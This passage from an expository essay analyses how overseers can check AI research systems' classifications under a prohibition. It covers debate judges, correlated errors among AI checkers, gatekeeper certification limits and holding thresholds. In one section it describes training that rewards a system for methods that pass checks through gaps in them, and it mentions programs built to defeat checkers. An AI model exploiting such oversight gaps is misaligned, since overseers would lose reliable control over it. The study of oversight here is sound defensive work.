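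The highest scores came from voting, in a reanalysis of judgments that people had already made. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not improve them. Judges' confidence was also somewhat informative. Among those who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right. An overseer who feels sure that the mineral is harmless might therefore still be wrong one time in four, even on questions where the literature already contains the answer.

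### AI judges and widening gaps

Research systems may produce far more classifications than people have time to judge, so developers would like to use weaker AI models as judges. The results are mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Accuracy for the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, worse than guessing. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a false belief about the topic, it chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards.

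Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation of when an AI judge benefits from hearing a critic. One model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model acting as judge decided whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

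The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. In the successful pairings, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting right ones barely changed. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

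If research prohibitions work the same way, overseers could get most of the benefit from a single independent objection to each "permitted" verdict, which would target the more dangerous error of allowing prohibited research. But they would have to be able to check the objection. When the objection is to a computer program, a judge can run the program on the input that supposedly breaks it. An objection to the mineral is just as useful if it can be tested in a box of damp rock, but much less useful if it comes down to a disagreement about energy barriers.

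Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measured this with games between AI models of different strengths, rated in Elo points. On this scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. The study also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. When the total gap across the chain was 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, which included finding a back door hidden in computer code. All four rates fell further with stronger systems. Even debate would fail about half the time at the 400-point gap, which would make it a poor safeguard against something that spreads.

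### What debaters learn from their judges

In most of the theory, an AI system has an advantage over its judge because it can compute more. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the advantage may lie more in facts the system has learned about the world. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of the problems that complexity theorists study. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, but Lechner and colleagues think it has probably learned which kinds of protein nature produces. A research system that had learned something similar about minerals would have trouble proving it in a debate, because the evidence would be in its training data.

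They therefore treat debate as a learning problem. For each question in a series, one debater proposes an answer, the two debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know only a set of standards that the judge might be applying, and have to work out the real one from the verdicts without ever seeing the true answers. In some cases, debaters who compete can't learn the standard at all, while debaters who cooperate learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. A procedure that works well for checking one answer may therefore be a bad way to teach debaters the standard.

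A judge's mistakes can greatly increase the number of mistakes the debaters make. Suppose the debaters would make *d* mistakes before learning from a perfect judge, and the actual judge gets *k* debates wrong. Lechner and colleagues show that in some problems, every learner will then make a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 20 and *k* is 10, that is around 200, ignoring constant factors. A system learning from ordinary labelled examples, with the same starting difficulty and ten wrong labels, would make around 44. The researchers constructed these as worst cases, and nobody has measured how close real training comes to them.

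This model describes arguments about the scope of a rule quite well. A research system trained through debate would learn what "copy" covers from its overseers' verdicts. If they mistakenly accepted the argument that a crystal can't copy itself because it has no instructions, the system could apply that reading to every self-converting material it discovered afterwards. Overseers would do well to train only on the verdicts they are surest of. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not control everything a debate conveys to its judges.

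### Questioning one system

Overseers may have only one system that understands the mineral. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a way for a person to test a system's claim without an opponent. The person repeatedly picks a detail to check, and the system supplies it. Each check that passes adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. She rejects it if any check fails or if her time runs out first.

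The method needs checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the system answers. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that supposedly has no clashes. An organiser who checks one of its 20 requirements at random has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding a clash if there is one. If she makes no mistakes, 59 random checks would bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. She would do better to check all 20 here, but random checks become useful when each bad schedule would fail many of them.

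People also make mistakes, and every extra check gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the system answers properly and the person checks correctly 99% of the time, a good schedule would pass all 59 checks only about 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues work out when a review can keep both kinds of error within chosen limits, given the reviewer's effort, expertise and fatigue. Splitting one hard check into several easier ones can help if the pieces are easy enough.

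Their guarantee is stronger than prover-estimator debate's because it limits the chance of accepting each false claim, not just the average chance over many claims. But it is narrower in that it covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it can't settle whether "copy" covers the mineral. It also takes the reliability of each check as given. Zhang and colleagues tried a related procedure on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, with a second AI model in place of the person. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the trial didn't measure how reliably a person would check.

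To use this method on the mineral, overseers could draw conditions at random from the research system's list of 1,000 and seal a grain in a box under each. If the grain spreads under only one of them, they would need about 3,000 random draws to be 95% sure of finding it, so testing the whole list once would be better. Neither approach would show that the grain spreads in damp rock if the system had left that condition off the list. A debating opponent could point out the omission, and overseers could then test damp rock too. But the opponent has to know about the effect of water and describe the conditions well enough for a technician to reproduce them in a box.

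## Checking one system against others

A copy of the research system would make a poor opponent in that debate, because it may know no more about the effect of water than the original. Overseers could instead ask a separately built system to classify the mineral, but even with a different maker, name and design, it might still miss what the research system missed. Two checkers are independent only if learning that one has misclassified a method gives no information about whether the other has. Their errors are correlated if they misclassify the same methods more often than they would by chance.

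### How many wrong permissions pass two checks

Suppose each checker misses a forbidden method with probability *q*. If the checkers are independent, both miss it with probability *q*². If they always miss the same methods, both miss it with probability *q*. The correlation *r* gives their position between these two cases, from 0 to 1, so the chance that both miss is

*q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

Suppose 2% of 10,000 methods are forbidden and each checker misses a forbidden method with probability *q* = 0.1. A single checker would let through 20 of the 200. Two checkers with independent errors (*r* = 0) would both miss 1% of them, or about 2. If their errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.5, both would miss 5.5%, or about 11.

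The average does not show which methods get through. Suppose 10 of the 200 were unfamiliar cases like the mineral, which both checkers always miss, and each checker independently missed 10 of the 190 familiar ones. The correlation would be nearly 0.5, and the second checker would catch nearly all of the first one's mistakes on familiar cases but none on unfamiliar ones.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

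Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority's output counts as correct. The method relies on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of that assumption.

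Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

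Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Using programs from two universities did not prevent this, since all the shared faults found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

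One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can measure the angle at one of the points, and the points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. A research system would make a similar mistake if it remembered copying from instructions but forgot copying by contact, which the rule also covers.

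About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the shared ones. If the second explanation is right, correcting a research system's obvious misclassifications would leave errors that another system is more likely to share. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Overseers are in a worse position, because nobody can debug their prohibition using discoveries that don't yet exist.

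Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one. However, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. Overseers who can't tolerate even one release of the mineral therefore can't rely on experiments to justify assuming that their systems fail independently.

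### Errors that AI systems share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of *r*.

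Accurate systems will also often agree because they are both right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues therefore measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). They divided 130 models into five groups by ability and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had AI judges mark other models' answers as right or wrong. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. A second system might likewise be most likely to approve a research system's classifications when the two make similar mistakes.

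Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On safety questions, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. If checkers' errors on forbidden methods also had a correlation of 0.56, and each checker missed 10% of the methods, about 12 of the 200 would pass two such checkers.

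Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel of *n* is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is now the average correlation between pairs. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is somewhat like deciding whether a rule covers a case. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the judges' errors may have been defensible readings. But on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7.

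Under the harm standard, a checker also has to forecast what a method will do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites other studies that found typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three systems all predicted that the mineral would do no damage, their agreement might therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one system's prediction.

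Some of this correlation could arise because certain questions are hard for all models. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, using 18 models from six families, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6. For each pair, they estimated a question's difficulty from the failures of the other 16 models. They then calculated how often two unrelated models would both fail at that difficulty and measured how far the pair's shared failures exceeded that rate, giving more weight to easy questions. They found more shared errors than difficulty explained, both within and across families.

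When three of the models judged answers to separate questions in law and business, their approval tended to be less reliable for models with which they shared more excess errors (a rank correlation of about 0.5). The method separates shared blind spots from difficulty, but overseers need to count both, because if every system finds the mineral hard to classify, the mineral may pass every check even though the systems have nothing else in common.

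The design of a test can also create apparent correlation. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found linked errors within a single model when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. The links disappeared when the answers were drawn independently. Across 24 models, the largest remaining pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, and this pattern depended on one small model. Overseers who measure *r* should therefore vary the prompts and the order of the options.

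### Why translation errors may coincide

Different systems' errors in applying a prohibition could be more correlated than their errors in science. One system might study a crystal by simulation and another from laboratory measurements, but both will read the same few words of the prohibition. They will also have learned those words from much the same human writing, in which the things that copy themselves are mostly organisms and machines. If nobody has written about whether a crystal copies itself, both systems will have to decide what "copies itself" means for a crystal, and both could choose "carries instructions for its own assembly".

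No experiment has measured this for research prohibitions, but a study of legal questions offers suggestive evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The study suggests that many of the shared errors come from attractive but wrong options. In the case of the mineral, "it has no genome, so it isn't copying" would be such an option.

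The research system could also pass a mistake on to the second one. If nobody else has studied the new phase, the second system must learn about it from the first one's report, which may never mention loose grains. Overseers could give the second system the raw measurements and ask it to classify the phase before it sees the report. It might then notice something the report left out.

Learning from the same texts can also make both systems right. If human writing clearly conveys the idea of copying, two systems may agree because both have understood it. Overseers can't tell from the agreement alone whether the systems share a misunderstanding instead.

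### Ways to make checkers differ

Researchers have tested several inexpensive ways to make AI judges' errors more independent, with mostly poor results.

| Difference between checkers | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Maker | Errors of leading models correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within one (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Wording of the prompt, or randomness of the answers | Correlation stayed at about 0.39 (Kohli) |
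| Reasoning written out before the verdict | Correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 (Kohli) |
| Architecture | Preliminary results suggest that it may not be enough (Goel and colleagues) |
| Level of ability | Correlation between leading and small open models was only 0.07 (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Training data | Not isolated in these studies, which mostly compare finished models |
| Method, such as simulation or measurement | Not tested on prohibitions |
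| Back-translation | Not tested in these studies |

Combining strong and weak models looks promising, but the weak ones make many more mistakes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the small open models were right only 66% of the time. Suppose a research system misjudges 10% of forbidden methods and 10% of permitted ones. A strong checker with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the system's, would leave about 10 of the 200 forbidden methods undetected. A weak checker with a 34% error rate and a correlation of 0.07 would leave about 9, but it would also object to around 2,900 methods that the system had correctly permitted, compared with about 510 for the strong checker.

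The weak checker's advantage could disappear on new science. The small models understood enough of the test questions to do better than guessing, but one that couldn't follow the mineral report might approve it every time. Its errors on familiar methods would still look independent.

Different training data might help more. A system trained mainly on physical measurements would not have learned from the same books about organisms and machines, so it might detect that grains convert their neighbours without first having to classify the grains. But it would still have to learn what the prohibition means, and if it learned that from the usual texts, it could end up with the same gap as the other systems. A fair test would be to train otherwise similar systems on different material and compare their errors on the same prohibitions.

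A better voting rule cannot supply information that all the checkers lack. When Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges with shared errors, accuracy rose from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so the adjustment for shared errors added only 0.1 percentage points.

An instrument is a more promising second checker because its result doesn't depend on a reading of the prohibition or any other text. The box of damp rock can reveal conversion even if every AI system has overlooked it. But it would be useless for most of the 10,000 methods, so its average contribution would look small. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) warns that average measures of independence can miss a check that is valuable only in a small, identifiable group of cases. Overseers should therefore judge the box by how well it works on materials that might spread.

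### Restating the classification in the old terms

In back-translation, a second system restates the research system's classification in the terms of the older science, and overseers compare the result with the original rule. Suppose the research system has turned the ban on self-copying into a condition on lattices and stored patterns. The second system is given only this condition and translates it as "forbids things that carry instructions for building more of themselves". Without understanding the lattices, overseers can see that the original rule didn't mention instructions, and ask what the added requirement would allow.

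The second system must not have access to the original rule, because it could repeat it. Even then, the check can miss a mistake that both systems make. Suppose both treat "copies itself" and "carries instructions for its own assembly" as the same idea. If the first system translates "copies itself" into the second phrase, the second system will translate it back as "copies itself", and the overseers will find nothing wrong because the wording matches their own.

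Overseers could reduce this risk by asking the second system to describe what the method does without using the prohibition's vocabulary. For example, "A grain that touches ordinary rock turns the rock into more of itself" uses none of the drafters' key words, and an overseer can decide whether it describes copying. Restating the method this way would probably be more useful than restating the rule. But the second system still has to recognise that the conversion matters, and the old terms may lack a distinction that the new science needs, just as "jade" was once a single name for two different minerals.

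Knight and Leveson describe related work in software engineering by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, who had two specifications written independently in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent. This exposed faults in the specifications before anyone wrote the programs. Prohibitions in ordinary language can't be compared so exactly, so people would have to judge whether a restatement matched. Planted errors, such as the condition about instructions, would show how reliably they do this.

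### Using disagreement as an alarm

If the rule settles a case and two systems classify it differently, at least one of them is wrong, no matter how correlated their errors usually are. A disagreement therefore always gives overseers something to investigate. Two systems that agree may both be right or may share a mistake.

In the earlier example, suppose the research system and a second checker each err on 10% of both forbidden and permitted methods. The research system would permit 8,840 of the 10,000 methods, and 20 of these permissions would be wrong, or about 1 in 440. If the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second checker would object to 450 of the 8,840, including 9 of the 20 wrong permissions. About 1 in 760 of the methods that both permitted would still be wrongly permitted. If their errors were independent, it would be about 1 in 4,000. Agreement is therefore some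 evidence that a permission is correct, but much weaker evidence when errors are correlated.

Experiments show the same pattern. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. When at least one dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Dissent was a useful warning, but it occurred on 681 of the 1,000 items, so overseers who investigated every case would have had to check most of the items. Confidence may not help them choose which agreements to trust. In a small sample, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, both usually gave it with high confidence.

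A majority vote would discard many of these warnings. If four systems permit the mineral and one objects that its grains convert rock, the only useful observation is outvoted. Overseers could instead investigate any objection to a permission, and ask the systems which measurement would settle the disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area that worked on this principle. Two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red whenever their results differed.

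Two systems might also agree that the rock converts but disagree about whether this is copying. The correct class may then be "undetermined". Overseers should therefore ask about the facts and the rule separately, as in a debate.

When every system permits something, no disagreement alerts overseers, so they need another way to choose which unanimous permissions to examine. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for factual claims where AI judges are likely to miss the same error, and sends the judges' high-risk approvals to be checked against outside evidence. Such evidence may not exist yet for a newly discovered mineral. Overseers would then have to produce it with the box of damp rock, even if every system had said the mineral was permitted.

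## What overseers can guarantee, and when to hold a method back

If the damp rock in the box converts, overseers know that the mineral spreads, but if it doesn't, they know only that the mineral didn't spread in that box during that month. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that a similar asymmetry holds for a gatekeeper of computer programs, even one who can read all the code and take unlimited time.

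### Why no rulebook clears every safe program

In Pérez-Acle's setting, an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper decides which may run. One operation, "opening the safe", is forbidden. A program is safe if it never performs that operation, however long it runs. The gatekeeper's rulebook can be any finite length, but every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For an unsafe program, the certificate is a number of steps within which the program opens the safe, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps. Given enough time, the gatekeeper can therefore confirm every violation.

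No rulebook can do the same for safe programs. A program that searches for a solution to a puzzle, and opens the safe only if it finds one, is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that cleared all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones would therefore contain a certificate for every insoluble puzzle. The gatekeeper could then determine whether any puzzle has a solution by searching for a solution and a certificate at the same time, since one of them must exist. But the puzzle can be whether some other computation ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer that question in every case.

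One such program tests Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks the even numbers in turn and opens the safe at the first exception. Pérez-Acle ran it past two million without finding one. Certifying that the program will never open the safe would amount to proving the conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to do for centuries.

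Many individual programs are easy to clear, such as one with no instruction for opening the safe. But any rulebook that never clears an unsafe program must also fail to clear infinitely many safe ones. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook cleared this program, the program would open the safe, so the rulebook can't contain the certificate. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but never cleared.

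A time limit helps, because the gatekeeper can run each program for the whole limit in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where opening the safe does no damage. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, since a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about AI systems, that no general procedure can certify safe behaviour in a practical amount of time without errors or omissions.

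### A list that leaves some safe methods out

The gatekeeper can still offer a useful guarantee by giving up on classifying every program. Let *P* be all the permitted programs and *O* the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list *A* such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

The list contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse, though it may omit other safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who always reaches a decision can meet both requirements exactly when such a list exists and a procedure can always tell whether a program is on it. Operating systems already use this approach with eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the core of the system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

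A simple list can exclude many safe models. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program-like model with three, four or five internal states, which are small enough to classify exactly. The simplest list admitted only models with no forbidden operations. It never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five.

For crystal research, overseers might list any experiment in which technicians grow crystals in a sealed vessel and melt everything before opening it. They could check a laboratory's procedure against this description without understanding lattice arrangements. The research system could study the mineral under these conditions, but selling blocks of it would not be on the list. Somebody would still have to show that melting destroys every grain, because in the ritonavir case a trace was enough.

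Pérez-Acle also advises people who write rules to require steps that an inspector can observe. For example, an inspector can certify that a technician sealed a grain in damp rock for a month and recorded the X-ray pattern before any sample left the building. Nobody can certify by observation that the laboratory will never release a self-copying material, and the test could still miss a hazard.

### Ordinary programs and programs written to fool the checker

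The theorem concerns the worst case, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often a simple check fails on ordinary programs. He generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Watching for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length.

He then tested eight checkers, each against programs written to defeat it. The one that ran each program for the full time limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, though he warns that tests on random programs don't show how often deployed AI agents would cause trouble.

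The methods a research system submits are unlikely to resemble random programs. If its developers reward it for projects that win approval, training may favour methods that pass the overseers' checks, including some that pass because the checks have a gap. This could happen without any intention to deceive. Overseers should therefore test their checks on methods that somebody has tried hard to get past them, as well as on a random sample.

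### How much carries over to science

The theorem comes from one preprint and covers programs judged by a fixed rule. It does not apply directly to a mineral, which cannot carry out arbitrary computations. Scientists have a different reason to expect the same asymmetry. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites Karl Popper's argument that experiments can refute a hypothesis but never prove it, and "this mineral never spreads" is such a hypothesis. A well-tested theory can still give strong grounds for believing it. For example, if the mineral were less stable than ordinary rock in all natural conditions, it would have no physical tendency to convert the rock. But that conclusion is only as reliable as the theory and measurements behind it, while a program's code fully determines what the program will do.

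Violations are harder to confirm in science than in software. In a sandbox, the gatekeeper can watch a program open a harmless copy of the safe within seconds. Physical experiments require fabrication, measurement, safety precautions and often long observation. If the mineral spread only across open ground, the only conclusive experiment might be to let it spread there, which is the accident overseers wanted to prevent.

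The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as opening the safe. Pérez-Acle notes that this is a specified event rather than a model of harm, and that his model has no uncertain cases. The overseers of the mineral can't call converted rock a violation until they decide whether the prohibition covers it. They may also change their reading later. A list that was sound when "copy" meant "carries instructions for its own assembly" could contain forbidden methods under a wider reading, so overseers who widened their reading would have to recheck the whole list.

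### The undetermined verdict

Overseers can class a method as undetermined, just as a gatekeeper who can wait doesn't have to admit or reject every program at once. They should record why, because the remedy depends on the reason. If nobody knows whether the mineral converts damp rock, they need an experiment. If everyone agrees that it does but it's unclear whether the result counts as a "copy" under the rule, whoever is responsible for the rule needs to decide what it covers. If the research system has good evidence but the overseers can't follow it, they need a better explanation or a test they can understand.

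"Undetermined" describes what people know about a method, while a hold is a decision to suspend work on it. Overseers might let an undetermined project continue if little is at stake, or hold a method that the research system has confidently permitted because a mistake would do so much harm.

Under Chow's rule, published in 1970, a classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is high enough, "no" when it is low enough, and declines to answer in between. With cut-offs at 20% and 80%, for example, it declines whenever the probability is between them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers exact probabilities impossible to obtain in practice, but *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only needs to know which side of each cut-off the probability falls on. Chow's symmetrical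 cut-offs are suitable when both kinds of error are equally bad. Where wrongly permitting a method would be far worse than wrongly banning it, overseers need to start holding methods back at a much lower probability that the prohibition applies.

### How low the probability must be

Let *p* be the probability that a method is forbidden. Let *B* be the benefit that overseers lose by holding it if it is in fact permitted, and *H* the harm if they let it go ahead and it is forbidden. Compared with holding, the expected value of going ahead is

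(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*

This is negative, so overseers should hold the method, when

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat someone who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version, in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient, and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. Holding a method back corresponds to treating the patient, so *B* and *H* swap places.

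Suppose that releasing the mineral if it is forbidden would do 10,000 times as much harm as holding it back if it is permitted. With *H* = 10,000*B*, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. Overseers would need about 30,000 clean audits by perfect auditors to show with 95% confidence that the average rate of wrong permissions was that low. Even then, they wouldn't know whether the mineral was riskier than the rest. In the earlier example, about 1 in 4,000 of the methods that two independent checkers both permitted would still be forbidden. That is about two and a half times the threshold, so if the stakes were the same for every method and overseers knew nothing more about each one, they would have to hold them all back.

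Tests of the particular method can lower *p* much further. Suppose the mineral starts with a 2% chance of being forbidden because it spreads, and a box test detects 99% of materials that spread, with no false alarms. A clean result reduces *p* to about 0.02%, still twice the threshold. A second clean test that fails independently reduces it to about 0.0002%. But if the mineral needs moisture to spread and both boxes contained dry rock, the second test would barely lower *p*.

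Containment helps by reducing *H*. The table below applies the holding rule to the mineral at three stages, using invented harm-to-benefit ratios.

| Stage | *H*/*B* | Hold if *p* exceeds | Before testing (*p* = 2%) | After one clean test | After two independent clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study in a sealed box | 10 | 9.1% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Production in sealed equipment | 1,000 | 0.1% | Hold | Continue | Continue |
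| Sale outside the laboratory | 10,000 | 0.01% | Hold | Hold | Continue |

Overseers can therefore allow the experiments that would inform a decision about release while forbidding the release, as long as nobody publishes the instructions.

### Choosing a cautious probability

When theories of the mineral disagree, averaging their predictions may hide a serious risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious guardrail for AI actions. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability, given the data, by the chance of harm under that theory. It uses the largest product as its estimate of risk and rejects the action if that estimate is too high.

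For example, suppose overseers give a 98% probability to a theory under which the mineral has a 0.1% chance of spreading, and 2% to a theory that includes the effect of water, under which the chance is 50%. The weighted average is about 1.1%, which would allow the sealed-box study. But the second theory has the larger product of probability and chance of spreading, so the cautious estimate is 50% and the guardrail would reject even that study.

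Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered and has a probability above zero. If nobody has thought of the effect of water, the guarantee no longer holds. The method can also be too cautious to be useful. In their experiment, a cautious guardrail rejected almost all actions, which kept deaths low but earned little reward.

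They suggest that a system could also keep considering several interpretations of a human instruction, so that it doesn't commit to a wrong one. A research system could give some probability to both the narrower and the wider reading of "copy". It would then have a reason to flag the mineral even if it thought the narrower reading more likely.

Overseers must also avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. The harm standard forbids a method because it would cause a certain kind of damage, so *p* already includes the chance of that damage. Suppose the mineral has a 0.1% chance of spreading and would do damage worth 10,000*B* if it did. Its expected harm is about 10*B*, so overseers should hold it. If they enter that expected harm as *H*, the threshold rises to 9.1% and they release it. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar error in medicine when doctors define a disease by the event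 that treatment is meant to prevent.

### Examining the people responsible

The holding rule depends on people who can judge whether the evidence about *p* is good. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing such people with comprehension audits. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and development and ask the staff who directed it to explain it without help from an AI system. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. The auditors give too little notice for anyone to learn the work from scratch. No one has to understand everything, but each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it.

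Staff need a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves, and why they made their decisions, and good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain the internal causes of an AI model's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

A serious gap in an important area is enough for a failure. The organisation must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the staff can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit can lose its authority to release anything and be required to withdraw affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the result is "Unable to Assess", which imposes the same restrictions as a failure until the meeting is held. An appeal doesn't lift the restrictions.

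Part of the motivation comes from a survey of public software projects from AI developers and other large organisations. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines was 36% of the early 2024 rate for all code when AI use was traceable, and 46% of that rate when it was not. Fewer comments could partly mean better code, and nobody has yet piloted the audits that would test how well staff understand the code.

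Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for AI development, and overseers would have to change them considerably to check prohibitions:

- **Questions.** Auditors would ask which standard the staff applied, which forbidden case the method most resembles, and what result would change the verdict. For the mineral, they could also ask what will happen to damp rock before anyone opens the box.
- **Grading.** The proposal does not count errors of scientific judgment as failures of comprehension. A team could explain the mineral perfectly, wrongly conclude that it isn't copying, and pass. An audit of a prohibition would have to grade the conclusion as well.
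- **Depth.** The exemption for causes that nobody in the field understands would have to go when those causes determine whether a method is forbidden.
- **Selection.** Seventeen random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of all projects would fail, but 90 are needed if the share is 5%. That can detect a widespread loss of understanding but would probably miss a single dangerous mineral, so overseers would have to audit every method whose release could do great harm.

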